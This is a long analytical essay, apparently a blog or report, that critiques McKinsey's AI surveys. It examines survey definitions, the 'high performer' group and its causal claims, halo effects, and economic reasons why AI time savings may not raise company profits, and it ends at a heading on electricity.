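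The survey's definition of "using AI" has also changed. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* gives the definition as AI in a core part of the business or at scale for 2017, AI embedded in a process or product for 2018, and adoption in at least one function from 2020. In 2025 and 2026, according to Tinkoff and colleagues, it was regular use in at least one function. These changes may matter a good deal. Reported adoption dropped from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, and McKinsey noted that it had asked about adoption differently in 2019.

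The technology changed even more than the definitions. Among organisations using AI in 2022, the most common type was robotic process automation, which 39% had. This software carries out routine office steps such as copying data between systems. Only 11% had transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, according to McKinsey. A company that counted as an AI user then had often paid for a specific project, such as predicting when machines would break down, and had probably worked out how much it should save. In 2026, a company can count as a user because its marketing department regularly drafts emails with a chatbot.

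This could explain why the share reporting a profit fell among organisations using AI while staying level among respondents as a whole. The companies with the best reasons to use AI may have started early, and those that adopted it later may mostly be light users that have gained little from it so far. If so, the flat overall share would reflect who has adopted AI more than whether it is profitable for heavy users. The editions can't confirm this, because McKinsey hasn't reported profit by how long an organisation has used AI.

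### Savings inside functions

Reported savings in individual business functions seem to have fallen sharply between the last two surveys. In 2025, 56% of respondents whose organisations used AI in software engineering reported lower costs there, compared with 33% in 2026. For IT, the share fell from 54% to 28%.

The fall in reported savings on software more likely reflects a change in the survey's question, which covered separate uses of AI in 2025 and whole functions in 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues flag this change in a note to the results. It's hard to believe that AI became much worse at saving money on software in a year when coding agents were spreading through the industry.

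Asking about whole departments rather than individual uses of AI could halve the share reporting lower costs, even if AI's effects were the same. Suppose software departments use AI to write, test and document code, and each use has a 25% chance of saving money, independently of the others. If one saving is enough to count a department as having lower costs, 58% of departments (1 − 0.75³) will be counted. If managers were instead asked whether AI had cut their department's total costs, some of those who reported a saving would say no, because a small saving on testing is outweighed by the cost of code-writing agents.

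McKinsey doesn't explain how it combined the answers in 2025, so the actual rule may have been different. The new wording is closer to what a finance director would want to know, but comparisons over time have to start from 2026.

### McKinsey's interest in the answers

McKinsey earns a lot from advice on AI, so it's reasonable to ask whether this has affected the numbers. Most respondents in both 2025 and 2026 did not report any gain in EBIT, which doesn't fit very well with the suspicion that McKinsey would exaggerate how well AI projects work.

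A gap is good for a consultancy in another way, though. Companies would need less help with AI if it clearly raised profits everywhere, and they would stop buying it if it were useless. Telling clients that their staff are more productive but their profits haven't moved is therefore a very good sales pitch. The finding may still be true, and the reports show no sign that McKinsey altered or hid answers to get it.

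The commercial interest probably has more influence on which questions McKinsey asks. Tinkoff and colleagues report whether organisations redesigned their workflows, set up a "transformation office" and had committed leaders, but not whether competitors forced prices down or customers demanded a share of the savings. A survey can support only the explanations its questions cover, and these mostly cover problems that a consultant could help to solve.

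The explanation has also changed little. In 2020, Michael Chui attributed the scarcity of large profits to technical difficulties and "the organizational changes required", and Chui's colleague Bryce Hall wrote in the same report that there was a "playbook" for success. In 2022, Chui again stressed how much organisational change AI requires, and saw a playbook emerging. In 2025, Hall noted in Singla and colleagues' report that the survey's ten leading practices covered all six elements of Rewired, McKinsey's playbook for such projects, but McKinsey had chosen which practices to test.

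Organisational change may have been the main obstacle in all those years, and it was a common complaint long before AI. But the technology went from predictive maintenance to chatbots to agents in that time, and a diagnosis that fits all three equally well is difficult to prove wrong.

McKinsey could settle several of these doubts without another survey. It knows each respondent's rank and the size of their organisation, and it has two years of answers from the 552 people who took part twice. Publishing the EBIT results for each of these groups, and the number who answered "don't know", would show whether chief financial officers report the same gap as everyone else.

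## The six per cent McKinsey calls high performers

McKinsey's advice to redesign workflows relies heavily on the answers of 92 people. These respondents counted as AI high performers in 2026 because they attributed at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and reported "significant" value from it. Tinkoff and colleagues compare them with the other 1,429 respondents whose organisations use AI, and present the differences as a lesson for organisations that haven't yet turned personal productivity into profit.

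The 5% is an estimate, while "significant" is an opinion, so a respondent can easily meet one condition and miss the other. Someone who puts AI's share of EBIT at 8% but doesn't consider it significant isn't counted as a high performer. McKinsey hasn't published how many respondents were excluded this way. Most of the 39% who saw any contribution to EBIT in 2025 put it below 5%, so fewer than 20% of respondents can have met the EBIT condition that year. About 6% were high performers. The "significant" condition may therefore have excluded anywhere from almost none to two-thirds of those who met the EBIT condition.

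### A lower bar than in 2020

McKinsey has changed its definition of a high performer over the years. In 2020, the term meant respondents who attributed at least 20% of EBIT to AI, and McKinsey still used that threshold in 2022. McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024) counted only generative AI and set the threshold at more than 10%. The current definition dates from 2025.

| Survey | Test | High performers | Other respondents | Share |
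|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | At least 20% of EBIT from AI | 81 | 949 | 8% |
| 2022 | At least 20% of EBIT from AI | – | – | About 8% |
| Early 2024 | More than 10% of EBIT from generative AI | 46 | 830 | 5% |
| 2025 | At least 5% of EBIT from AI, and "significant" value | 109 | 1,644 | 6% |
| 2026 | At least 5% of EBIT from AI, and "significant" value | 92 | 1,429 | 6% |

The middling firm from the earlier example needed a saving of 0.53 to reach 5%. It would need 2.5, nearly five times as much, to reach 20%.

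The 46 high performers of early 2024 all attributed at least 10% of their employer's EBIT to generative AI, and 42% of them also attributed more than 20% to older kinds of AI. About 19 people therefore attributed over 30% of their employer's profit to AI. Most of the 46 worked at organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue, where one successful product or a thin margin can produce such a high share.

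The shares in the last column range from 5% to 8%, but this doesn't establish that there is a stable group of high performers. The tests differ, and the shares cover only organisations that use AI, a group that has grown enormously. McKinsey also hasn't shown that the same organisations qualify from one year to the next.

### What the 92 do differently

Almost three-quarters of the 2026 high performers said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55% in 2025. A quarter of other respondents said the same, up from 20%.

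About 80% of both high performers and the rest were using AI for efficiency. But most high performers were also pursuing growth or innovation, compared with roughly half of the rest. They were twice as likely to say that senior leaders showed commitment to AI, and twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring its impact. They were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.

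They use more of it too, particularly agents:

| 2026 survey | High performers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Scaling software coding agents | 40% | 20% |
| Scaling other AI agents | 40% | 15% |
| Built some software in-house instead of buying it | Nearly half | 31% |
| Expect to raise AI investment by at least 10% next year | More than half | 36% |
| Costs have constrained their use of coding agents | 18% | 6% |

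Ninety-two people is a small group, so each of its percentages is rough. Taking "nearly three-quarters" as 74%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 92) = 0.09

or 9 percentage points, before any allowance for McKinsey's weighting. The true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 83%. That hardly matters for the comparison with other respondents, because a gap of 49 points is far too large to be luck. It matters more for the rise from 55%, where the margin is about 13 points. High performers probably did redesign more in 2026 than in 2025, but the increase could have been 6 points or 32.

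Most respondents whose organisations redesigned their workflows, as McKinsey recommends, were not high performers, at least not yet. They included 74% of the 92 high performers, or 68 people, and 25% of the 1,429 others, or 357 people. So only 16% of the roughly 425 respondents whose organisations redesigned workflows were high performers. The rate among those whose organisations didn't was about 2%, so high performers were about seven times as common where workflows had been redesigned. An executive thinking of paying for a redesign would surely want to know how few organisations got the result after redesigning, which can't be worked out from the share of high performers that redesigned their workflows.

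### From a correlation to a recommendation

To get from these figures to advice, McKinsey needs something like the following argument:

1. High performers' organisations really do make more profit from AI than others.
2. They redesign their workflows far more often.
3. The link with redesign remains after allowing for the other things they do.
4. The redesign came before the profit and helped to cause it.
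5. Other organisations that redesign their workflows can therefore expect more profit from AI.

The survey supports the claim that high performers redesign more often, provided respondents describe their employers accurately. The claim about profit is based on the same respondents' estimates, which have the attribution problems already described.

McKinsey has twice used statistics to argue that workflow redesign stands out from other practices. In its July 2024 survey, it tested 25 organisational attributes and reported that workflow redesign had "the biggest effect" on whether an organisation saw EBIT from generative AI. Of respondents at organisations using generative AI, 21% said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows.

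But that report linked other factors to profit besides redesign. Among larger companies, having the chief executive oversee AI governance had the most impact on EBIT. Among 12 practices for adopting and scaling AI, tracking well-defined performance indicators had the most. Cutting jobs was also near the top of the list. McKinsey uses "correlated" with profit and "impact" on profit interchangeably, though they mean different things.

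In 2025, Singla and colleagues applied relative weights analysis to 31 variables. Organisations that redesign workflows also tend to have committed leaders and big budgets, so a simple comparison can't show which of the three is associated with high performance. Relative weights analysis accounts for this overlap when dividing the total explained variation among the variables. Workflow redesign was one of the strongest contributors.

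This is better than comparing percentages one at a time, but it has limits. With 109 high performers and 31 variables, there were fewer than four high performers per variable, so another sample could easily produce a different ranking. If an important cause is missing from the list, the method divides its influence among the practices that go with it. The method also gives the same answer whether redesign leads to profit or profit leads to redesign.

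### Profit may come before redesign

Suppose a retailer adds an AI pricing tool to its existing systems and makes a lot of money from it. In response, the board doubles the AI budget, sets up a transformation office and orders every department to redesign its workflows. A year later, an executive answers McKinsey's survey and reports high profits from AI and a fundamental redesign of workflows. Both answers are true, but the redesign didn't cause the profit.

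High performers in McKinsey's 2026 survey were 3.3 times as likely as others to intend to transform their business with AI over the next three years. Those plans can't have raised EBIT in 2026. They may reflect a long-standing ambition that did, but they may equally reflect the confidence of people whose first projects went well.

McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* goes further, taking the 2025 answers to this question as a sign that bold moves can pay off. That year, 50% of high performers and 14% of others expected transformative change. The gap is slightly inflated because the comparison group of 1,884 includes 240 people whose organisations don't regularly use AI and presumably have few plans for it to transform them. If none of those 240 expected a transformation, the figure for the rest of the group was 16%, and high performers were 3.1 times as likely to expect one, not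 3.6 times as published.

### Some firms are just better run

In the 2020 survey, high performers were nearly twice as likely as others to report that their organisation's total EBIT had grown by 10% or more in 2019. They were also more likely to rate their top executives as "very effective". McKinsey listed both as strengths of companies that do well with AI, but they could also mean that well-run companies do most things well, including AI, reorganisations and making money. McKinsey didn't follow up on these findings in later editions.

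In an invented example, 500 of 1,500 organisations are well run and 1,000 are ordinary. The well-run ones are more likely both to redesign their workflows and to profit from AI. Within each group, organisations that redesign are exactly as likely to be high performers as those that don't. Across all 1,500, redesign would still be associated with high performance, even though it made no difference.

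| | Well run | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Redesigned workflows | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| High performers | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| High performers that redesigned workflows | 42 | 2 | 44 |

A survey of these organisations would find that 6% were high performers, and that 49% of the high performers had redesigned their workflows, compared with 25% of the others. A consultant could truthfully report that high performers were about twice as likely to have done so, but organisations that redesigned their workflows as a result would gain nothing.

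The real figure is about 74%, so good management explains only half the gap in this example, even though a well-run organisation is seven times as likely as an ordinary one to be a high performer. The difference between the two types would have to be extreme to produce the whole gap. General competence probably explains a good part of McKinsey's result, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### One person, both answers

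The same person tells McKinsey how much profit AI has produced and how thoroughly the organisation has changed, so the two answers can be correlated even if profit and organisational change are not. An executive who spent two years leading an AI redesign has good reason to call the change fundamental and its value significant. A sceptical colleague might call the same project a software upgrade and put its contribution at 1% of EBIT. McKinsey would count the executive's company as a high performer that redesigned its workflows, but if the colleague had answered, it would count the same company as an ordinary respondent that didn't.

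The definition has made this worse since 2025, because it now includes "significant" value. Respondents who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to qualify for the group, so the group's enthusiasm is partly a result of how it was selected.

Measuring impact is an even clearer case. An organisation that doesn't track AI's contribution to profit will struggle to credit it with 5% of EBIT, however large that contribution is. Tracking can therefore turn a respondent into a high performer without raising profit. This may partly explain why performance indicators came out so well in July 2024.

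In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a related problem, which he called the halo effect: people infer something's particular qualities from their general impression of it. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) applies the idea to business research. People describe a profitable company's leaders as visionary and its strategy as clear, then call the same leaders arrogant and the same strategy confused when profits fall. In the late 1990s, journalists praised the networking equipment maker Cisco for handling acquisitions well and looking after its customers. After the technology bubble burst, they criticised it on both counts, although by Rosenzweig's account it had hardly changed.

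The best evidence for the effect comes from an experiment in which Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well on a task and others that they had performed badly, although all had done about equally well. Members of the "successful" groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. Hearing about the result changed how people described even work they had done themselves.

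McKinsey's own journal, McKinsey Quarterly, published a version of this argument. *The halo effect, and other managerial delusions* names the journal among the places where contaminated research has appeared. Rosenzweig also criticises *In Search of Excellence*, the 1982 bestseller in which two McKinsey consultants, Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, drew eight practices from 43 excellent American companies. Over the next five years, profitability fell at 30 of the 35 companies with available figures. Some decline is normal after an exceptional run, but one this widespread suggests that the eight practices had not made the companies excellent.

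McKinsey's survey avoids one of that book's mistakes by comparing high performers with everyone else. But several of its questions are the kind most prone to the halo effect. Whether leaders show "true ownership" of AI is a matter of impression. In 2025, 48% of high performers strongly agreed that their leaders did, compared with 16% of others. In the same report, every management practice tested was associated with more value from AI, as were all 12 adoption practices in July 2024. The practices may all work, but a halo effect could also produce these results.

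There are reasons to doubt that this is all a halo effect, though. High performers differ from others about as much on fairly concrete matters, such as scaling coding agents, as they do on their opinion of their leaders. They also report more problems. In early 2024 they were more likely than others to have experienced every negative consequence of generative AI that McKinsey asked about, and 70% had had difficulties with data. In 2020 they saw more of their AI models go wrong during the pandemic. A halo effect should make people play down such problems. It's more likely that high performers do use AI more, and so run into more of its problems.

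The 2020 survey also found a few practices that were about equally common in both groups, including running quick tests and collecting feedback from the business. A strong halo effect should have made high performers report those practices more often too.

### What counts in McKinsey's favour

The best reply to these objections is that the pattern keeps recurring. High performers stood out for their practices in 2020, when AI mostly meant forecasting and automation, and they still do now that companies use AI agents. McKinsey has changed the threshold, the questions and most of the respondents since then, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke.

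Repeating the survey does not reduce bias, however. Rosenzweig distinguishes noise from bias. More data averages out random errors, but if every survey is biased in the same direction, the average will be too. Each edition asked one person about both practices and profit, and in each one good companies could have been doing everything better.

Stronger evidence, gathered in a different way, comes from the last great wave of office technology. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied American firms' use of computers. They found that computers were complementary to a way of organising work with broader jobs, decisions made lower down and self-managing teams, meaning that each was worth more in the presence of the other. The version published three years later (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002)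 reports that the pattern also appears in productivity regressions, which relate a firm's output to the labour, capital and technology it uses.

That result doesn't depend on a manager's guess about how much profit came from computers, so it avoids the worst of the halo problem and makes McKinsey's explanation much more believable than the survey alone does. But it's still a correlation among firms that chose whether to reorganise. It also concerns a specific kind of reorganisation, while McKinsey's "fundamentally redesigned workflows" could mean giving claims handlers more authority or taking it away.

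Redesign seems likely to have some effect on profit. The size of that effect is unknown, but it is almost certainly smaller than the sevenfold difference in the survey.

### How to find out

The cleanest test would be an experiment inside large companies. Researchers would randomly assign 200 similar units, such as bank branches or claims offices, to four groups. One group would carry on as before, one would get AI tools, one would redesign its workflows without AI, and one would do both. After a year or two, the researchers would compare profits using the accounts rather than anyone's opinion.

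The group that redesigns without AI is easy to leave out, but it is needed to tell whether redesign makes AI more valuable. Suppose average profit per unit is 100 with no change, 101 with AI alone, 104 with redesign alone and 110 with both. AI then adds 1 to a unit with old workflows and 6 to one with new workflows, so redesign makes AI worth 5 more. If the last figure were 105, AI would add 1 either way, and redesign would still raise profit but wouldn't make AI more valuable. McKinsey's survey can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have begun to run randomised trials on reorganising firms around AI, though experiments on whole companies are harder than experiments on branches.

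If random assignment is impossible, researchers could follow companies that redesign different departments at different times and check whether profits rise after each redesign and not before. Interviewers who don't know a company's results could judge how much its workflows had changed, which would remove most of the halo effect.

McKinsey could start with the 552 people who answered the survey in both 2025 and 2026. If they resemble the full sample, about 455 of them worked at organisations that were using AI in 2025 but were not yet high performers. Roughly 90 of those had already redesigned workflows and 365 hadn't. If 10% of the first group and 3% of the second became high performers by 2026, the difference would be 7 points, with a margin of error of a little over 6. That's barely enough to rule out chance, and the difference could still arise because better-run firms are more likely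 both to redesign workflows and to become high performers. But the comparison would at least show whether the redesign came before the high performance.

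## Why time saved at work may not become profit

Failure to redesign workflows is one possible reason profits stay flat when staff become more productive. Economists and operations researchers have described several others, most of which could affect even a well-run firm.

The middling firm from the earlier tables can show how they work. It has revenue of 100, staff costs of 30 and EBIT of 10, in millions of dollars, and its 500 employees cost an average of $60,000 each. Suppose AI saves half of them 4% of their time, or 1.6 hours in a 40-hour week. That time is worth 30 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.6, which is 6% of the firm's EBIT. The firm pays 0.2 a year for AI, or $800 per user. What happens to EBIT depends on how much of the saved time becomes lower cost:

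| Share of saved time that becomes lower cost | Cost saved | AI bill | Change in EBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| A third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

In the last row, EBIT falls to 9.95, even though all 250 users could truthfully tell McKinsey that AI improves their productivity. Even in the first row, AI contributes only 0.4 of the 10.4 EBIT, or 3.8%, which is below McKinsey's 5% threshold.

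### Ten jobs' worth of hours, but no spare jobs

The 250 users together save 400 hours a week, which is as much as ten people work. But that time is spread across all 250 of them, at about an hour and a half each. If they work in 25 teams of ten, each team saves 16 hours a week, which is less than half of one person's job, so no team can do without anyone.

If the firm pays for some of its labour by the hour, it can turn those hours into money by cutting overtime or using fewer contractors. It can also leave posts empty when people resign, provided it can move the remaining work between teams. Otherwise its wage bill stays at 30, and staff might use the time to clear a backlog, write longer reports or go home a little earlier. Some of this is good for the firm, but little of it raises this year's EBIT.

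The other way to profit from the saved time is to sell more. If each extra dollar of sales adds 60 cents in materials and other costs, the firm needs 1.5% more sales to raise profit by 0.6% of its current sales. Salespeople with an extra hour and a half a week might manage that, but payroll clerks can't.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, blame "organizational inertia". They found that open-source software developers with AI shifted their time from managing projects to writing code, while traditional companies often changed little about how they worked, even when individuals became more productive. If this explanation is right, profits should rise first where many people do the same job or where firms buy labour by the hour, as in call centres. Surveys have also tried to measure what people do with the time.

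### A faster step in a slow process

Saved time can also fail to increase output because the rest of the process is no faster. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers that split a task among several processors. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole process = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper about AI in hardware design, gives an example in which a step that takes 20% of a process's time becomes 20 times faster. At the middling firm, this step might be writing up price quotes. Each quote takes ten hours, with two for writing and eight for costing, engineering checks and approval. AI cuts the writing to six minutes, so the quote takes 8.1 hours and the process is 1.235 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the process would be only 1.25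 times as fast.

The share of the work that AI speeds up usually matters more than how much it speeds it up:

| Share of time AI can speed up | AI is twice as fast | AI is 20 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 10.3 | 20 |

In the formula, each step waits for the one before, but *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real work isn't like that. If someone writes up the quote while the engineers are still checking it, faster writing doesn't get it to the customer any sooner, but it still saves the firm nearly two hours of the writer's time. So a bottleneck prevents a firm from delivering more or sooner, but not necessarily from cutting costs at the faster step.

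The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to human effort, treating the unfamiliar part of a job as the part AI can't speed up. But the paper notes a counterargument, Gustafson's law, that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. Doing more is profitable for a firm only if customers want more of the work that has become easy.

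In the economic model from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automation depends on the order of tasks as well as on how many of them AI can do. Suppose a job has six half-hour steps and AI can do three of them, but a person needs ten minutes to check its work each time it hands over. AI saves 80 minutes if its three steps are consecutive, because the person checks once, but only 60 if they alternate with human steps, because the person checks three times. A firm that can reorder the steps gains 20 minutes without better AI, which is an argument for McKinsey's kind of redesign.

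Other models apply the same idea to whole economies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which plenty of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that improve slowly are "weak links" that hold back growth. It also mentions a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The bottom row of the table shows the same thing on a small scale.

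If bottlenecks explain the gap in McKinsey's survey, people working on the faster steps should report large gains while work piles up before the slower steps. Profits should then rise in jumps as firms fix one slow step after another.

### Checking and correcting

The slow step is often the person who checks what AI has produced. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives a stream of tasks, such as insurance claims or changes to software. AI drafts an answer at almost no cost, a person reviews it, and some errors get through and come back later as extra work. The human time that an AI-assisted task needs is, on average,

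review time + chance of a missed error × time to fix it

AI saves labour only if the time spent reviewing its work, plus the average time spent fixing errors the reviewer misses, is less than the time needed to do the task by hand. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and reviewing an AI draft of it takes 20 minutes. One draft in 20 contains an error that the reviewer misses and that takes 400 minutes to fix. The average time per task is then 20 + 400 / 20 = 40 minutes, so AI saves a third of the time. If the error took 800 minutes to fix, AI would save nothing.

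This can lead even careful, honest people to overestimate the saving. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a task that used to take 60 will report saving two-thirds of the time. If a colleague in another department then spends 20 minutes fixing the errors, the reviewer may never hear about them, and the firm has saved only half as much as the reviewer believes. At the middling firm, that would reduce the 0.6 to 0.3.

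Bartolucci and Vivo's more surprising result is that AI can reduce the average time per task and still make customers wait longer. In a queue, one very long job holds up everything behind it. Their formula gives the following waits before work on a task begins, if tasks arrive at random, the team handles them one at a time, and every task done by hand takes exactly an hour:

| | By hand | With AI |
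|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average wait, with five tasks every ten hours | 30 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Average wait, with nine tasks every ten hours | 4.5 hours | 2.9 hours |

For the quieter team, AI nearly doubles the wait, because an occasional task now takes seven hours. The busier team benefits because it was nearly overwhelmed, so any reduction in its average workload helps a lot. If only one draft in 100 contained a costly error, the quieter team's average wait would fall to 11 minutes. Better models could therefore remove much of this problem, unless reviewers respond by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, sensible reviewers also check less when they are short of time.

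Some of the extra work is less visible. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that tools that are simple to use move the complexity elsewhere in the organisation. A wealth adviser at the bank Morgan Stanley gets a summary of a client meeting, a draft email and updated records within seconds, where this once took half an hour. The tool depends on data systems that comply with financial regulation, procedures for controlling the risk of errors, and specialists who oversee it. If the middling firm needed two such specialists at $100,000 each, its AI costs would double to 0.4.

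### When every rival has the same tool

So far, the firm has lost part of the 0.6 internally. But even if it turned every saved hour into lower costs, it could still lose the whole 0.6 by passing the savings on to customers as lower prices.

If all its rivals have the same tool and save just as much, they can keep undercutting each other until the saving is gone. Revenue drops from 100 to 99.4, costs drop from 90 to 89.4, and EBIT is 10 again. (The AI bill doesn't affect the argument, so it can be left out here.)

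Whether AI contributed to this firm's EBIT depends on the comparison. If the firm had gone without AI while its rivals used it, it would have had to match their prices, with revenue of 99.4, costs of 90 and EBIT of 9.4. AI therefore adds 0.6, which is 6% of the firm's EBIT and enough to meet McKinsey's threshold. But if nobody in the industry had AI, EBIT would still have been 10, so AI contributed nothing. Two finance directors who understood their business perfectly could therefore give McKinsey opposite answers.

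There is evidence that most of the value of new technology goes to customers. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared productivity growth with profit margins across the US economy outside farming and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of that value between 1948 and 2001, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%. Innovators kept about 7% at first, and Nordhaus assumed that this share shrank by about 20% a year as others copied or overtook them. At that rate, it falls to about 2.6% after five years and 1% after ten.

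The 2.2% leaves out part of what innovators earned, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on their investment. The figure also depends on the assumed rate of decline, and a relationship between two economy-wide averages can't show what happened at any one firm.

More importantly, most companies in McKinsey's survey are not innovators in this sense. An innovator has a patent, a secret or at least a head start, whereas a firm that subscribes to a chatbot is using a product its rivals can buy the same day. The closest case in Nordhaus's paper is probably better weather forecasts. They are available to everyone, so the savings go entirely into lower prices. Similarly, farming productivity grew very quickly without making farmers especially profitable.

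Adopters of a common tool may therefore keep even less than innovators do, at least in competitive industries. Hasan and colleagues similarly argue that adopting AI no longer gives a firm an advantage by itself, but using it with expertise and workflows that others lack still can. Firms with few competitors can also keep more of the saving, and early adopters may do well for a year or two because price cuts take time.

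If competition is the main explanation, prices should fall fastest in industries where AI saves the most, and early adopters' extra profit should fade as rivals catch up. Companies hoping to copy McKinsey's high performers would then struggle to keep any extra profit, because once everyone has copied a redesign, the savings go to customers through lower prices.

### Higher pay

A 2% pay rise across the middling firm would also use up the 0.6. The firm may have little choice, because people who get more done are also worth more to other employers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that in the simplest textbook model of economic growth, wages rise at the same rate as productivity, so workers and owners keep the same shares of income.

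AI could also push wages down. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect pay to rise when AI takes over the easier parts of a job and leaves the parts that need an expert, and fall when it lets many more people do work that only experts could do before. A firm whose experts become easier to replace might therefore gain more than the value of the time AI saves. Higher pay could explain flat profits at a firm whose AI users have had unusually large pay rises, but not at firms where pay has hardly moved.

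### Why AI bills rise while tokens get cheaper

The firm's AI suppliers also take a share of the gains. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of the tokens they sell fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The paper also finds much more competition among suppliers. By a standard measure of concentration, the market went from the equivalent of about two equal-sized suppliers to nearly five in three years.

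Yet companies' AI bills have risen by an estimated 320%, while the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has fallen by 98%, according to an article on token prices in The Next Web. If the average price companies pay had also fallen by 98%, they would be using 4.2 / 0.02 = 210 times as many tokens. The real increase is probably smaller, because companies keep moving to newer and more expensive models, so their average price falls more slowly. IDC (2026), a market research firm, cites data showing that this average fell by about half in a year.

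Changes in billing have made the extra use more expensive for customers. *Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) reports that the major suppliers have replaced fixed fees per user with charges per token. Roni Karp, who runs a cloud-management software company, told Daly that coding tools can now cost $800 or $1,000 a month for each developer. At $800 a month, the middling firm's $200,000 a year would cover tools for about 21 developers. A developer who costs the firm $60,000 a year would have to save 16% of their time to pay for the tool, four times the share that the firm's AI users save.

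Cheaper tokens can also raise a firm's bill by making new uses worthwhile. Suppose the middling firm's 0.6 comes from 20,000 contract reviews a year. Each one saves an hour, worth $30, and uses $10 of tokens. The firm has also considered using AI for 80,000 customer emails, each of which would save six minutes, worth $3, but use $4 of tokens. Then the price of tokens halves. The contracts now cost $5 each and the emails $2, so the firm uses AI for both:

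| | Old price, contracts only | New price, contracts only | New price, contracts and emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| AI bill | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Change in EBIT if all saved time becomes lower cost | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.58 |
| Change in EBIT if a quarter does | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The bill has risen by 30% even though the price of tokens has halved. If all the saved time lowers the firm's costs, the firm benefits. If only a quarter of it does, each $2 email saves the firm only 75 cents, and these losses cancel the firm's entire gain from cheaper tokens. A manager who values saved time at full wages would still approve the emails, as would an employee who likes having fewer emails to write and never sees the bill.

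Economists usually say that a price cut raises total spending only when demand is elastic, meaning that use grows by proportionally more than the price falls. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen with tokens, including how lower prices make new uses worthwhile, like the emails. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that demand was inelastic overall, though some very cheap models attracted much more use. If that also holds for companies, lower prices alone can't explain their higher bills. The better explanation is that AI can now do more, including the software development by agents that Michael Chui mentioned.

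*AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a debate that has moved from whether AI works to whether organisations can sustain the spending. One in five of McKinsey's respondents had already reported cost limits, but rising AI costs aren't a bad sign in themselves, as the last column of the table shows. If token costs explain McKinsey's gap, though, the firms that use the most AI should report time savings, but not profits, well above average.

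### Paying first, profiting later

A more hopeful explanation is that the profits will come later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, a firm has to train its staff, develop new processes and often rethink what it sells. This work is an investment because it brings benefits for years, but accountants mostly record it as an ordinary cost.

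Suppose the middling firm spends 0.5 on training and reorganisation in each of the first two years, and as a result turns more and more of its saved time into money. If the 1.0 were spent on machines, the accounts would spread the cost over the machines' lifetime. The last column of the table treats the training in the same way, with a lifetime of five years:

| Year | Gain from AI | AI bill | Training and reorganisation | Reported EBIT | EBIT with training spread over five years |
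|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.45 | 9.85 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 10.7 | 10.5 |

Reported EBIT dips and then climbs above where it started, roughly like a letter J. It understates the firm's performance at first, while the firm is building something that its accounts don't include, and overstates it later, when the firm is using what it has already paid for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply this argument to a country's productivity statistics, but it works in much the same way for one firm's profit.

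The table shows both an accounting distortion, which explains the difference between the last two columns, and a real delay in profit, which matters more here. Even with the cost of training spread out, EBIT stays below 10 for two years. An executive who told McKinsey in the second year that AI had not yet raised profit would be right under either accounting method.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate investments that don't appear in a company's accounts. If a company buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute most of the difference to the training and new processes that went with the computers. This method depends on investors valuing the company correctly. When excitement about AI is great, a high share price may reflect hope more than well-trained staff.

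A later version of the paper, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. The difference comes mainly from software and, to a lesser extent, computer hardware. The effects of AI at that time were "small but growing".

### What happened with electricity

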